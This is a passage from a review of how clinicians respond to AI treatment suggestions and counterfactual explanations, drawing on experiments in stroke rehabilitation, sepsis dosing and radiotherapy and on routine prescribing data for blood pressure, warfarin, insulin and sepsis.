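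These interviews show the kinds of objection clinicians raise but give little evidence of how common each one is. Only one person raised the question about endless other patients. Each interview covered the three explanations, the use of AI in hospitals, trust and training in about 30 minutes. The interviewer found participants through personal contacts, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more willing to take part. Two of the ten who discussed the explanations said they already knew feature importance scores and might be biased towards them.

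The clinicians also had no decision to make. *Clinicians' Voice* suggests using feature importance scores for quick decisions and counterfactuals for detailed analysis or audits. That seems reasonable, but it extrapolates from the clinicians' comments on a toy example.

### When the model is wrong

Lee and Chew did observe decisions. Seven therapists with five to 25 years of experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a wrist to the mouth as if to drink. They first scored on their own how far the arm moved and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk. Then they saw a neural network's score with an explanation and gave a final score. Ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation did the same.

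In one condition, participants saw a chart of the three movement features that counted most, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the other, they also saw counterfactual explanations in words. DiCE searched for three counterfactuals close to the patient's data, changing only the features in the chart and keeping them within ranges taken from normal movements. In one example, the network's score would fall from 2 (full range of motion) to 0 (limited) if the patient had raised the arm less to the side and bent the elbow less.

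This counterfactual shows the therapist what the network would classify as a poor movement, and the therapist can compare that with the video. Because the prediction is an assessment, nobody would read the counterfactual as advice to move the arm less.

Lee and Chew chose the videos so that the network was wrong about five of the eight in each condition. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and here runs from 0 to 100. When the network was wrong, the therapists scored 8.6 points lower after seeing its answer with the chart than in their first assessments. When they also saw counterfactuals, they scored 2.8 points lower. The students' scores fell by 18.0 points without counterfactuals and 14.0 points with them.

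Lee and Chew's explanation is that a counterfactual makes people think about what would change the network's answer, and so review it more critically. For the therapists, the effect may have been less specific, judging by the number of decisions in each category. The table gives the extra rejections of the network's answer when participants also saw counterfactuals, as a share of all decisions in each category.

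| | Extra rejections when the network was wrong | Extra rejections when the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Students | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The students became better at telling the network's wrong answers from its right ones. The therapists rejected more of both, in almost equal proportion, so the counterfactuals seem to have made them more sceptical of the network in general. This helped because the network was wrong about most of the videos.

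At these rates, counterfactuals would help the therapists only if the network was wrong at least 48% of the time. If it were right about 80 of 100 videos, counterfactuals would lead the therapists to catch about six more mistakes but reject about 23 more correct answers. The network's F1 scores in ordinary testing were 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation, so it is usually much more reliable than it was in the experiment. The calculation is only a rough guide, because seven people are too few to estimate such rates precisely and therapists might be less suspicious of a network that was usually right. When the network was right, the therapists who saw counterfactuals still improved slightly on their own first scores.

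The participants' opinions of the two versions did not match these results. Therapists and students found the version without counterfactuals more useful, less effortful and less frustrating, and they rated their trust in it at 74 out of 100, against 45 for the version with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew see the lower trust as an advantage, since the network was right about only 37.5% of the videos. In the internship experiment, by contrast, most career counsellors preferred the counterfactual feedback, although it slowed their students down. In both experiments, people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanation to use.

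When Lee and Chew asked people which version they preferred, the group split evenly. Both the table and the text report an even split, although the table lists eight answers for the seven therapists. One therapist found the chart "faster to read and process", while another said the counterfactuals helped to "confirm any doubt during the assessment". Therapists took 70 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 49 without.

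Presentation may explain part of this. The feature scores were shown as a picture and the counterfactuals as sentences, and the clinicians in the Dutch interviews also preferred visual explanations. A chart showing the original and altered movements side by side might have been as quick to read as the feature scores.

The experiment could not show whether closeness matters, because all the counterfactuals were close to the patient's data. A distant counterfactual might work better for checking the network, because a therapist can see a large difference in elbow movement on a video and may miss a small one. But it might work worse if it described a movement so poor that any network would score it 0.

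### Targets and prescriptions

Lenatti and colleagues' survey has the most explicit comments on the size of the suggested changes. All seven clinicians accepted the targets for the 63-year-old woman, but three found the BMI reduction for the man with severe obesity too small. The woman's BMI falls by 3.7 points and the man's by 4.1, so the two changes are almost equal under any distance measure that scales BMI the same way for both patients. But her target of 25 is the upper limit of the normal range, while his target of 40 is the threshold for the most severe class of obesity. The clinicians seem to have judged the changes mainly by the resulting BMI rather than by the size of the reduction.

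The comparison was confounded because the other targets and the patients also differed. The samples were also very small. If three of seven clinicians object, the true share among all clinicians could plausibly be from 10% to 82%. Even if all seven agree, 40% of all clinicians could still disagree.

The survey also asked about goals, and a doctor can agree with a goal without agreeing with the treatment needed to reach it. The woman's targets included lowering her systolic pressure from 133 to 114 mmHg. According to averages from the blood pressure trials, one drug at its standard dose would lower a pressure of 133 by about 6 mmHg, so a fall of 19 would take several drugs, or one drug and a large change in weight and diet. The clinicians who found 114 reasonable did not have to say whether they would prescribe that treatment to a woman whose pressure was 133.

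*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* argues that minimal changes to a model's input are fundamentally insufficient for clinical recommendations, because treatment unfolds over time, and calls for sustained interventions that pursue a goal. The three clinicians who objected to the man's target would probably agree, as would a doctor who treats sepsis early and aggressively. However, this is an argument by researchers about how clinicians reason, and it still needs to be tested with clinicians making the choices.

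Such a test would show each clinician two counterfactual explanations for the same patient, from a model that takes treatment as an input. Both would have to reverse the prediction, look plausible and respect the patient's contraindications, but one would involve a larger change than the other. Stated preferences have been a poor guide to behaviour, so each clinician should write a prescription before seeing the explanations and again afterwards, as the therapists scored each video twice. The prescriptions would show whether clinicians who like the smaller change as an explanation make the larger one in practice.

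In the loan experiment, online workers chose the closer of two options 64% of the time. If clinicians had the same preference, the test would need about 100 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from random choice. With one choice per person, that is more than three times as many clinicians as the four existing studies had together. Asking each clinician about several patients would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

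Results also depend on who takes part. In the sepsis interviews, more experienced physicians were more confident in accepting or rejecting a recommendation, while younger ones tended to agree with it. A study with mostly junior doctors could therefore find that they accept small and large changes alike.

Another approach would be to let doctors ask for a different answer. *A Prototype of an Interactive Clinical Decision Support System with Counterfactual Explanations* (Liedeker and Cimiano, 2023) describes a diagnostic system that uses a Bayesian network, whose structure people can inspect directly. Liedeker and Cimiano want to find out which explanations medical experts find most useful, and whether experts trust the system more if they help construct the explanation. If a similar system covered treatment, a doctor could reject a 15 mg increase in drug A because it was too small to matter,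 or because the patient's ankles were swollen, and ask for another option. A record of these requests would show how often doctors move away from the nearest counterfactual and in which direction.

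## How far clinicians move towards an AI's treatment suggestion

Several research teams have asked clinicians for a decision, shown them an AI's advice, and asked again. None of these experiments used counterfactual explanations, but they recorded whether clinicians followed the suggestion fully, partly or not at all. If clinicians usually move only part of the way, they might accept a small suggested change more easily than a large one, but the change they end up making might be too small to help the patient.

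### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice measure how far a person moves towards it:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe 20 mg of a drug, the software suggests 40 mg, and the doctor settles on 30 mg. The doctor has moved 10 mg of the 20 mg difference, so the weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the planned dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the suggested dose. A final dose of 45 mg would give 1.25 and one of 15 mg would give −0.25, so researchers often limit the values to the range from 0 to 1.

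The weight is how far a doctor moves from their initial dose towards the suggested one, as a fraction of the gap between them, and it can depend on the size of that gap. A doctor who starts at 20 mg and will add at most 5 mg has a weight of 0.25 if the software suggests 40 mg, and a weight of 1 if it suggests 25 mg. The weight should fall as the gap grows if clinicians are more receptive to nearby suggestions, and stay roughly constant if they discount all advice by about the same proportion.

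### Survival estimates in Vienna

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, measured weight on advice among 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care physicians in Vienna, using an AI that estimated survival rather than suggesting treatment. For each of 59 real patients, the physician read the file, estimated the patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care, saw the AI's estimate, and then gave a second estimate. Finally, the physician chose between intensive and palliative care, assuming the pandemic had left too few beds.

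Both systems showed the physicians the same number, which came from a published scoring formula for COVID-19. One system also showed a chart of randomly generated values as an explanation. The physicians believed that both were machine learning systems and that the chart explained the estimates.

The median weight on advice, the fraction of the way a rating moved towards the advice, was 0.33. It was 0 in 30% of cases and had a median of 0.5 in the rest, so Laxar and colleagues suggest that physicians either dismissed the advice or met it halfway. But the quartiles they report show that about 20% of all ratings moved up to a third of the way, 25% moved between a third and 56% of the way, and 25% moved further. Only about a third of the ratings that moved therefore ended near the midpoint.

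The explanation, a random chart, made no clear difference to the weight physicians gave the AI's suggestion (median 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without). But it apparently increased their trust. When Laxar and colleagues later asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with the explanation and 4 to the one without.

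The typical rating moved only 4 percentage points, but that could matter for a patient near the threshold for admission. Physicians were 50% likely to admit a patient whose chance of survival they estimated at about 51%, and each further point raised the odds of admission by 16%. A 4-point increase would raise the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

Averaging two estimates of the same quantity makes sense because their errors partly cancel out, but compromise makes less sense for many treatments. For example, half the usual dose of an antibiotic is not a sensible compromise between giving the drug and withholding it.

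### Doses for patients with sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested dosing advice from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. The system sorts patients into 750 states and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for each.

In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each completed four practice cases, then chose both doses for the next hour for 12 patients. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. One condition showed only the patient's data, and the other three showed additional information. The table shows how far doses differed on average from those that other doctors chose for the same patients with the data alone.

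| What the doctor also saw | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI's doses and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences in the two AI conditions were statistically significant, but those for other doctors' doses were not. The explanation listed the five features in which the patient was most typical of the state the AI had chosen. It did not increase the shift, and how useful doctors said it was did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Some doctors said the listed features made little physiological sense.

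The AI's advice changed prescriptions, but these figures don't measure how much of the gap between their own dose and the AI's doctors closed. Nagendran and colleagues counted 50 ml more and 50 ml less as the same shift, so a doctor who moved away from the advice added to the total. They also compared different doctors, who would have disagreed somewhat anyway. The 70 ml shift when doctors saw other doctors' doses was not distinguishable from chance, so part of the 90 ml shift may also be ordinary disagreement.

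Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than they chose unaided, and less when it was lower. Perhaps some doctors raised their doses to follow the advice while others did not. The reduced variation with lower recommendations may partly reflect the fact that doses cannot fall below zero, which leaves less room for them to differ.

### Taking part of a recommendation

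In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied what clinicians do with a recommendation they only half accept. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four real patients with sepsis. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and picked moments when its recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Each participant treated the first patient alone and the other three with the AI's advice. For both fluids and vasopressors, participants could start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

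Participants matched the AI on both treatments 42% of the time with its advice and 33% of the time without it. But the AI's plan, reduced to these simple choices, was the same as the senior doctors' majority choice for two of the four patients, so many of the matches are weak evidence of the AI's influence. Participants departed from the senior doctors' choice in 36 of the 72 decisions made with advice, and only six of those 36 matched the AI on both treatments.

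From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | judged parts of the advice separately, and kept to their own plan in half of their decisions |
| Consider | 3 | took the advice whole in three of nine decisions and otherwise decided alone |
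| Trust | 2 | accepted at least part of the advice every time |

In total, the advice did not affect 45 of the 72 decisions. Seniority did not explain the differences, since both clinicians in the trust group were senior doctors, as were five of the seven who ignored the advice.

In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators agreed with the AI's advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both. Some accepted the plan but changed its timing. One, for example, would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. The negotiators discussed the exact dose in 12 decisions and mostly rejected it.

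Partly adopting an AI's suggestion can change more treatments than following it fully. For one patient, the AI recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids, while most senior doctors chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor. A clinician who combines the two plans gives more of both, and so changes two treatments instead of one. One participant did something similar, accepting a recommendation to start vasopressors and then deciding to "give a little fluid too". Nobody knows whether such a mixture works better or worse than either plan, because the AI had not recommended it.

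Some participants objected that the recommended doses were too small. One said of 75 ml of fluid over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Guidelines suggest about 30 ml per kilogram for a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure, which is 2,100 ml for someone weighing 70 kg. The AI's doses were low because its developers had divided the recorded doses into groups of roughly equal size, and in most four-hour periods patients had probably received little fluid. A counterfactual search that takes its scale from the spread of recorded doses could also recommend too little for the same reason.

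Participants were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable or when they were unsure themselves. One participant would have tried fluids first but went along with the AI because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". The size of the suggested change seems to have mattered less to these participants than how confident they already were.

The small rise in agreement with the AI is weak evidence that its advice influenced participants, because they always assessed the patient without advice first, and practice alone could have changed their later answers. They also couldn't examine the patients, and eleven said they would want a bedside test, such as an ultrasound scan, before deciding.

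### When the advice is dangerous

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues moved the task to a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

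The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. They changed their own prescription in 46% of cases.

Clinicians can recognise an extreme dose fairly easily, but Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem.

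Each recommendation came with four explanations, including the patient features that most influenced it and the predicted change in mortality. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. The physicians also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

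The explanations therefore did not appear to protect clinicians from bad advice. They had little chance to, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. But according to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations also did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), an experiment on choosing antidepressants.

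The two simulator papers together allow a rough estimate of how much physicians narrowed the gap between their initial dose and the AI's. One reports the average change in dose, and the other reports the remaining difference between the final dose and the AI's.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid: average change (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Fluid: distance remaining | 171 | 155 |
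| Fluid: rough share of the gap covered | 32% | 21% |
| Vasopressor: average change (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Vasopressor: distance remaining | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Vasopressor: rough share of the gap covered | 20% | 21% |

The shares are approximate because the changes come from all 38 physicians, while the remaining distances come from the 19 with eye-tracking data. Rounding alone means that the 20% could be anything from 10% to 30%. The shares still agree with Festor and colleagues' own measure of influence, which was calculated in the same way as weight on advice and did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

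Festor and colleagues think unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from normal practice. The fluid results fit this explanation, but the vasopressor results do not. The unsafe vasopressor doses were several times farther from the physicians' own doses than the safe ones were, yet the physicians moved about eight times as far towards them. That change of 0.08 is twice the average distance between one physician's first dose and the group's average.

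So physicians could decline to order the recommended dose and still let it affect the dose they chose. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which reduced the danger.

### Does a nearby suggestion carry more weight?

In the simulator, unsafe advice was both more distant and worse, so we can't separate the effect of distance from that of quality. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) related distance to acceptance more directly. Cancer doctors reviewed patients partway through a course of radiotherapy and chose the dose for each remaining session. Software then recommended a dose and plotted the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of causing complications across a range of doses, and the doctors chose again. Nine doctors assessed eight patients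 with lung cancer, and eight doctors assessed nine with liver cancer.

The doctors changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions. The farther the recommendation was from a doctor's first dose, the more the doctor tended to move towards it, with correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. We would expect the opposite if doctors simply refused distant advice.

However, the correlation doesn't show that doctors gave distant advice as much weight as nearby advice. Larger gaps would produce larger moves if every doctor covered a fifth of the gap, but they could also do so if the share covered fell somewhat as the gap grew.

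Measuring both the gap and the adjustment from the doctor's first dose also pushes the correlation up. If a doctor happened to choose a low dose the first time and a more typical one the second time, both would be larger, even if the doctor had ignored the software. Asking some doctors for a dose twice without showing them any advice would reveal how much of the correlation arises this way.

Individual cases suggest that doctors' clinical reasons mattered more than the distance between their first choice and the recommendation. One doctor changed no lung doses, explaining that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose. For a liver patient, the same doctor first chose 7 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session, and the software recommended 4.2. The doctor went down to 4, slightly past the recommendation, which gives a weight on advice of 1.07. The software's estimate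 of tumour control was almost the same at every dose, so the doctor saw little reason to expose the patient to more radiation.

Another doctor gave the software the highest trust rating for every lung patient and never changed a dose. That doctor may have already agreed with the recommendations or trusted them without acting on them.

For liver cancer, doctors were more confident in doses close to the standard 10 gray per session, both before and after seeing the advice. The link was weaker for lung cancer, and was clear only after Niraula and colleagues excluded the two doctors who never changed a dose. If closeness makes doctors more comfortable prescribing a dose, it may be closeness to standard practice, which no patient-specific distance formula measures.

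The results suggest that clinicians discount most advice, whether it is close to their own judgement or far from it. Laxar and colleagues report that across experiments on taking advice, people move on average about 30% of the way from their own judgement to the advice, though some research has found that the size of the gap matters. The similar share in Vienna is therefore not evidence that clinicians especially prefer small changes. Clinicians choosing treatments also kept their first plan more often than the 30% in Vienna, in 54% of cases in the simulator and in 43% and 53% in the radiotherapy study. A reluctance to change prescriptions at all, similar to therapeutic inertia in routine care, would produce the same pattern.

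### Halfway to the nearest counterfactual

Discounting is a particular problem for the nearest counterfactual, because making only part of the change does not reverse the prediction. The hypothetical blood pressure patient takes 20 mg of drug A and needs 35 mg to reach the threshold. A doctor who had planned to leave the dose alone and moves halfway towards the suggested dose prescribes 27.5 mg. The patient's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the model still predicts uncontrolled blood pressure. The interval explanations that Maragno and colleagues compute allow for small shortfalls, such as 2 mg, but not one of 7.5 mg.

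The software could exaggerate its suggestions to make up for clinicians moving only part of the way. If they go halfway, it would have to suggest 50 mg to get them to 35 mg, or about 65 mg at the median weight on advice in Vienna. This exaggeration would be dishonest. It would also be dangerous, because some clinicians adopt a suggestion in full and nobody in the example's data takes more than 40 mg.

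These experiments also measure distance from a different starting point than a counterfactual search does. A search measures distance from the patient's present treatment, while weight on advice is measured from the clinician's own plan. Suppose a second doctor had already decided to raise drug A to 40 mg. The suggestion of 35 mg is a small change for the patient but is lower than this doctor planned, and a doctor who moved halfway towards it would prescribe 37.5 mg. The minimal suggestion would then have weakened a treatment that was already sufficient according to the model.

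Some choices have no halfway point, and clinicians may handle these differently. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians took the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the cases where it differed from theirs. The lack of a middle option may explain this high rate, but so may the fact that a diagnosis is easier to check than a treatment plan. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026), physicians who imagined deciding on a prescription relied more on their own examination, and less on the AI, than those who imagined deciding on a referral.

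A suggestion can also influence clinicians by bringing a treatment to mind. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 doctors training in critical care used several kinds of AI display while treating sepsis patients. For one patient, 19 of them saw a display that mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors who worked without AI considered them.

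Some of these displays merely listed diuretics among the options. One doctor who would otherwise have watched and waited said the treatment seemed reasonable once it was on the screen. Weight on advice can't measure this effect, because the doctors had no initial dose to measure from. A search that prefers small changes to existing doses could easily leave out such an option.

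## How clinicians change treatment in routine care

The doctors in these experiments knew that researchers were recording their choices, and no real patient received the doses they chose. Prescribing records and guidelines give a better idea of what doctors do in routine care. Doctors often leave blood pressure treatment unchanged, they adjust warfarin and insulin in small steps, and they make large changes within hours when treating sepsis.

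### Blood pressure

Therapeutic inertia is the failure to start or intensify a treatment when its target is not met. Abellán Alemán, Sánchez-Rubio Lezcano and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management*, measured it in 711 high-risk patients in Spain. Among patients who took their drugs as prescribed, doctors did not change the drugs over 90 days for 49.3% of those with uncontrolled blood pressure, 31.1% of those with uncontrolled diabetes and 38.2% of those with uncontrolled cholesterol. Under the study's protocol, doctors were supposed to intensify treatment in these patients, so inertia may be more common in ordinary care.

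Doctors sometimes leave treatment unchanged even when the next step is easy. *Long-Term Efficacy and Safety of a Novel Low-Dose Triple Single-Pill Combination* followed 50 people on a pill that contains three blood pressure drugs and comes in three strengths. After six weeks, 23 were above the target for home blood pressure. Doctors did not intensify treatment for 16 of the 23, although a stronger version of the pill was available.

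When doctors intensify treatment, they often raise a dose. Aubert, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *Factors associated with antihypertensive treatment intensification and deintensification in older outpatients*, used the pharmacy records of 1.33 million US veterans aged 65 or over. To add up doses of different drugs, they counted half of each drug's maximum beneficial dose as one unit. Within 90 days of a visit, the total rose for 29.6% of patients, fell for 19.9%, and stayed the same for the rest. In 63% of the increases, the number of drugs did not change.

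Clinicians were more likely to increase the total dose when blood pressure was higher, but by less than one might expect. At a systolic pressure of 160, well above the goal of 140 that applied at the time, the estimated chance of an increase was 41% and of a reduction 16%, which leaves about 43% of patients on the same total dose.

*Adding a New Medication Versus Maximizing Dose to Intensify Hypertension Treatment* (Aubert, Sussman and colleagues, 2021) covers 178,562 veterans with a systolic blood pressure of 130 or more whose doctors had intensified their treatment. Three quarters got a higher dose and one quarter got a new drug. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the study started with 487,000 veterans above 130, so fewer than one in ten of these got a new drug. Leaving treatment unchanged was not always inertia, since a pressure of 135 met the goal at the time.

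Among the veterans, a new drug lowered blood pressure by only 0.8 mmHg more than a higher dose after three months and 1.1 mmHg more after a year, well short of its advantage in the placebo-controlled trials. One likely reason is that the share of patients who stayed on the intensified treatment was 15 percentage points lower when it involved a new drug. This is some of the best evidence from routine care for small changes, because a change patients keep up can help more than a stronger one they abandon. But the study was observational, and the researchers could balance the two groups only on what the records contained.

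In other records, doctors more often added a drug than changed a dose. In *Factors affecting the changes in antihypertensive medications in patients with hypertension*, adding a drug from another class was the most common change. Among patients who took only a calcium channel blocker, 101 of 152 changes added a drug and six raised the dose. Hospital doctors also seem to prefer starting and stopping drugs to adjusting doses. *Impact of changes in antihypertensive medication on treatment intensity at hospital discharge* found changes to 352 of 804 blood pressure drugs. Of these changes, 230 started or stopped a drug and 111 altered a dose.

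The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025), a summary of the blood pressure guideline, recommends that people with stage 2 hypertension (140/90 or higher) start on two drugs from different classes, preferably in a single pill. A counterfactual search that counts changed features would treat this as two changes and rank it behind starting either drug alone, even though a patient on the combined pill takes only one tablet a day.

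### Warfarin and insulin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose based on the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and for most patients they aim for 2 to 3. *Guidance for the practical management of warfarin therapy* recommends changing the weekly dose by 5 to 20% when the INR stays out of range. If a patient with previously stable results has one reading that is out of range by 0.3 or less, it recommends keeping the dose and testing again within 7 to 14 days. Such a reading is probably random variation, and changing the dose in response may make the INR less stable.

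*Evaluation of the Long-Term Impact on Quality*, a study of patients with poorly controlled INRs, gives more specific rules. The table applies them to someone who takes 5 mg a day.

| INR | Change in weekly dose | Change from 35 mg a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or lower | +20% | +7 mg |
| above 1.5 and below 2.0 | +5% | +1.75 mg |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | none | none |
| above 3.0, up to 3.5 | −5% | −1.75 mg |
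| above 3.5 and below 5.0 | −20% | −7 mg |

With 5 mg tablets that can be halved, the smallest possible increase is 2.5 mg a week, or 7%, taken as an extra half tablet on one day.

These steps are minimal relative to the patient's own dose, a measure that most counterfactual searches do not use. A search might instead divide each change by the spread of doses among patients. *Anticoagulation quality with warfarin therapy, and associated factors among adult outpatients*, a study from western Ethiopia, reports an average dose of 4.5 mg a day with a standard deviation of 1.9 mg. A change of half a standard deviation looks small, but it is 0.95 mg a day. That is 21% of the average dose, already more than the largest recommended step, and 38% of a dose of 2.5 mg a day.

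Doctors often leave the dose unchanged after a low INR. In the same study, they raised it after 288 low INRs and did not adjust it after 558. *Quality of anticoagulation management with warfarin among outpatients in a tertiary hospital*, from Addis Ababa, reports that doctors there raised the dose after 51% of low readings, left it unchanged after 35%, and lowered it after 14%. Lowering it is puzzling, because a low INR means the blood clots too easily. But we can't read the 35% as an error rate, because the low readings include both INRs of 1.9, where waiting may be right, and INRs of 1.2, where it is not.

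Insulin guidelines also recommend small steps, but in quick succession. *Evolution of Guideline Recommendations on Insulin Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes an international recommendation to add two units of long-acting insulin every three days. The Indian guideline, *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, gives an option in which patients add one unit if their fasting blood sugar is 110 to 139 mg/dL, two if it is 140 to 180, and four if it is higher. After a low reading they cut the dose by 10 to 40%, so the steps down can be much larger than the steps up.

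How fast an insulin dose rises depends as much on how often it is raised as on the size of each increase. *The glucose management of gestational diabetes in the UK* surveyed hospitals that treat diabetes in pregnancy. The median increase was two units, but the dose rose by 4 units a day on the fastest schedule and by 0.3 on the slowest.

Most counterfactual searches return only the end point of a treatment change, without the steps for reaching it, which matters if someone reads the explanation as a prescription. Suppose a patient takes 23 units of insulin and the nearest input that reverses the prediction has 40. That is a large change to make in a single step. If the doctor adds two units every three days, it takes nine steps and a little under four weeks, and the doctor can stop early if the patient's blood sugar falls sooner than the model predicted.

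Doctors also tend to raise doses more slowly than the guidelines suggest. *A study to assess the unmet medical needs* followed people with type 2 diabetes on long-acting insulin, and doctors recommended two-unit increases to about half of them. After 24 weeks the average dose had risen by 4.9 units, which is less than three such increases. Some patients will have reached their target early and others will have needed reductions, but the schedule allows for 56 increases in that time, so the small total reflects infrequent increases as much as small ones.

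### Sepsis

For possible septic shock, guidelines recommend a large, immediate change in treatment. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international panel, recommends giving these patients antimicrobials, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate before giving antimicrobials. If infection is unlikely, they should withhold antimicrobials and monitor the patient. The size and speed of the change therefore depend on how dangerous it would be to wait. In the original case the patient is often on no antibiotic, so the closest treatment is to give none.

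Clinicians adjust vasopressors in a series of small steps. The panel recommends aiming for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and adjusting the drug to stay within about 5 mmHg of it. In *Multi-complexity measures of heart rate variability and the effect of vasopressor titration* (2016), Brown, Sorensen and colleagues studied 95 patients with septic shock at a hospital in Utah. The patients had a median of 12 dose increases in 24 hours, and one had 49. In a typical patient, only 28% of the increases kept the pressure above 60 mmHg for an hour without another adjustment.

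Bedside nurses made most of these adjustments at their own discretion. Software that divides the record into four-hour steps, as the AI Clinician does, would merge about two adjustments into what looks like one decision. A change that looks moderate in the data may have been several small ones, most of which did not work.

A low starting dose of norepinephrine can be a mistake in septic shock. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, reports that patients with severely low blood pressure who started on 0.025 or 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute often did not reach the target pressure within an hour. Starting at 0.1 raised the pressure further and faster. But a faster rise does not guarantee a better outcome. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reports that two large randomised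 trials of starting vasopressors early found no gain in survival among unselected patients.

When the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, the panel suggests adding a second drug, vasopressin. The 2021 version of the guideline set the threshold at 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a range that *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* notes came from expert practice, not trials. Here too, the advice is to add a drug rather than raise the dose of the current one.

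Once the laboratory results are in, the panel instead advises doctors to narrow the antibiotics or stop those the patient no longer needs, but doctors often don't. *Epidemiology and Outcomes of Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic De-escalation in Patients with Suspected Sepsis* examined 124,577 patients in 236 US hospitals who were on broad antibiotics and had no resistant bacteria in their cultures. By the fourth day, doctors had narrowed treatment for 21.8% and stopped it for 7.7%. Half of the hospitals had rates between 21% and 38%.

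Sicker patients were less likely to have their treatment reduced, which may be reasonable caution. But the evidence so far does not suggest that reducing it is dangerous. *Sepsis in Frail Older Adults*, a review, describes a study of more than 36,000 patients in which those whose treatment was reduced on day four were no more likely to die within 90 days and had shorter hospital stays. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Day-4 antipseudomonal and anti-MRSA de-escalation was not associated with higher mortality*, also found no higher mortality in intensive care. These comparisons rely on records, so confounding by indication could make reductions look safer than they are.

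### Copying undertreatment

A programmer who wanted counterfactual explanations to suit clinicians could learn from these records which changes clinicians make. In the loan experiment, weights estimated from people's earlier choices predicted their later ones quite well. Applied to these records, the same approach would give higher penalties to changes that clinicians make less often.

If penalties were based on the veterans' records, raising a dose would get a lower penalty than adding a drug, because doctors did it three times as often. For a patient on one drug at its standard dose, with a systolic pressure of 150 and a target of 130, the method would tend to suggest a higher dose. Based on the trial averages, doubling the dose would lower his pressure to about 148 or 149, and adding a second drug would lower it to about 144. Neither would reach the target, but the method would tend to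 suggest the less effective change because it is more common in practice, and a doctor may take that suggestion as confirmation that a small change is enough.

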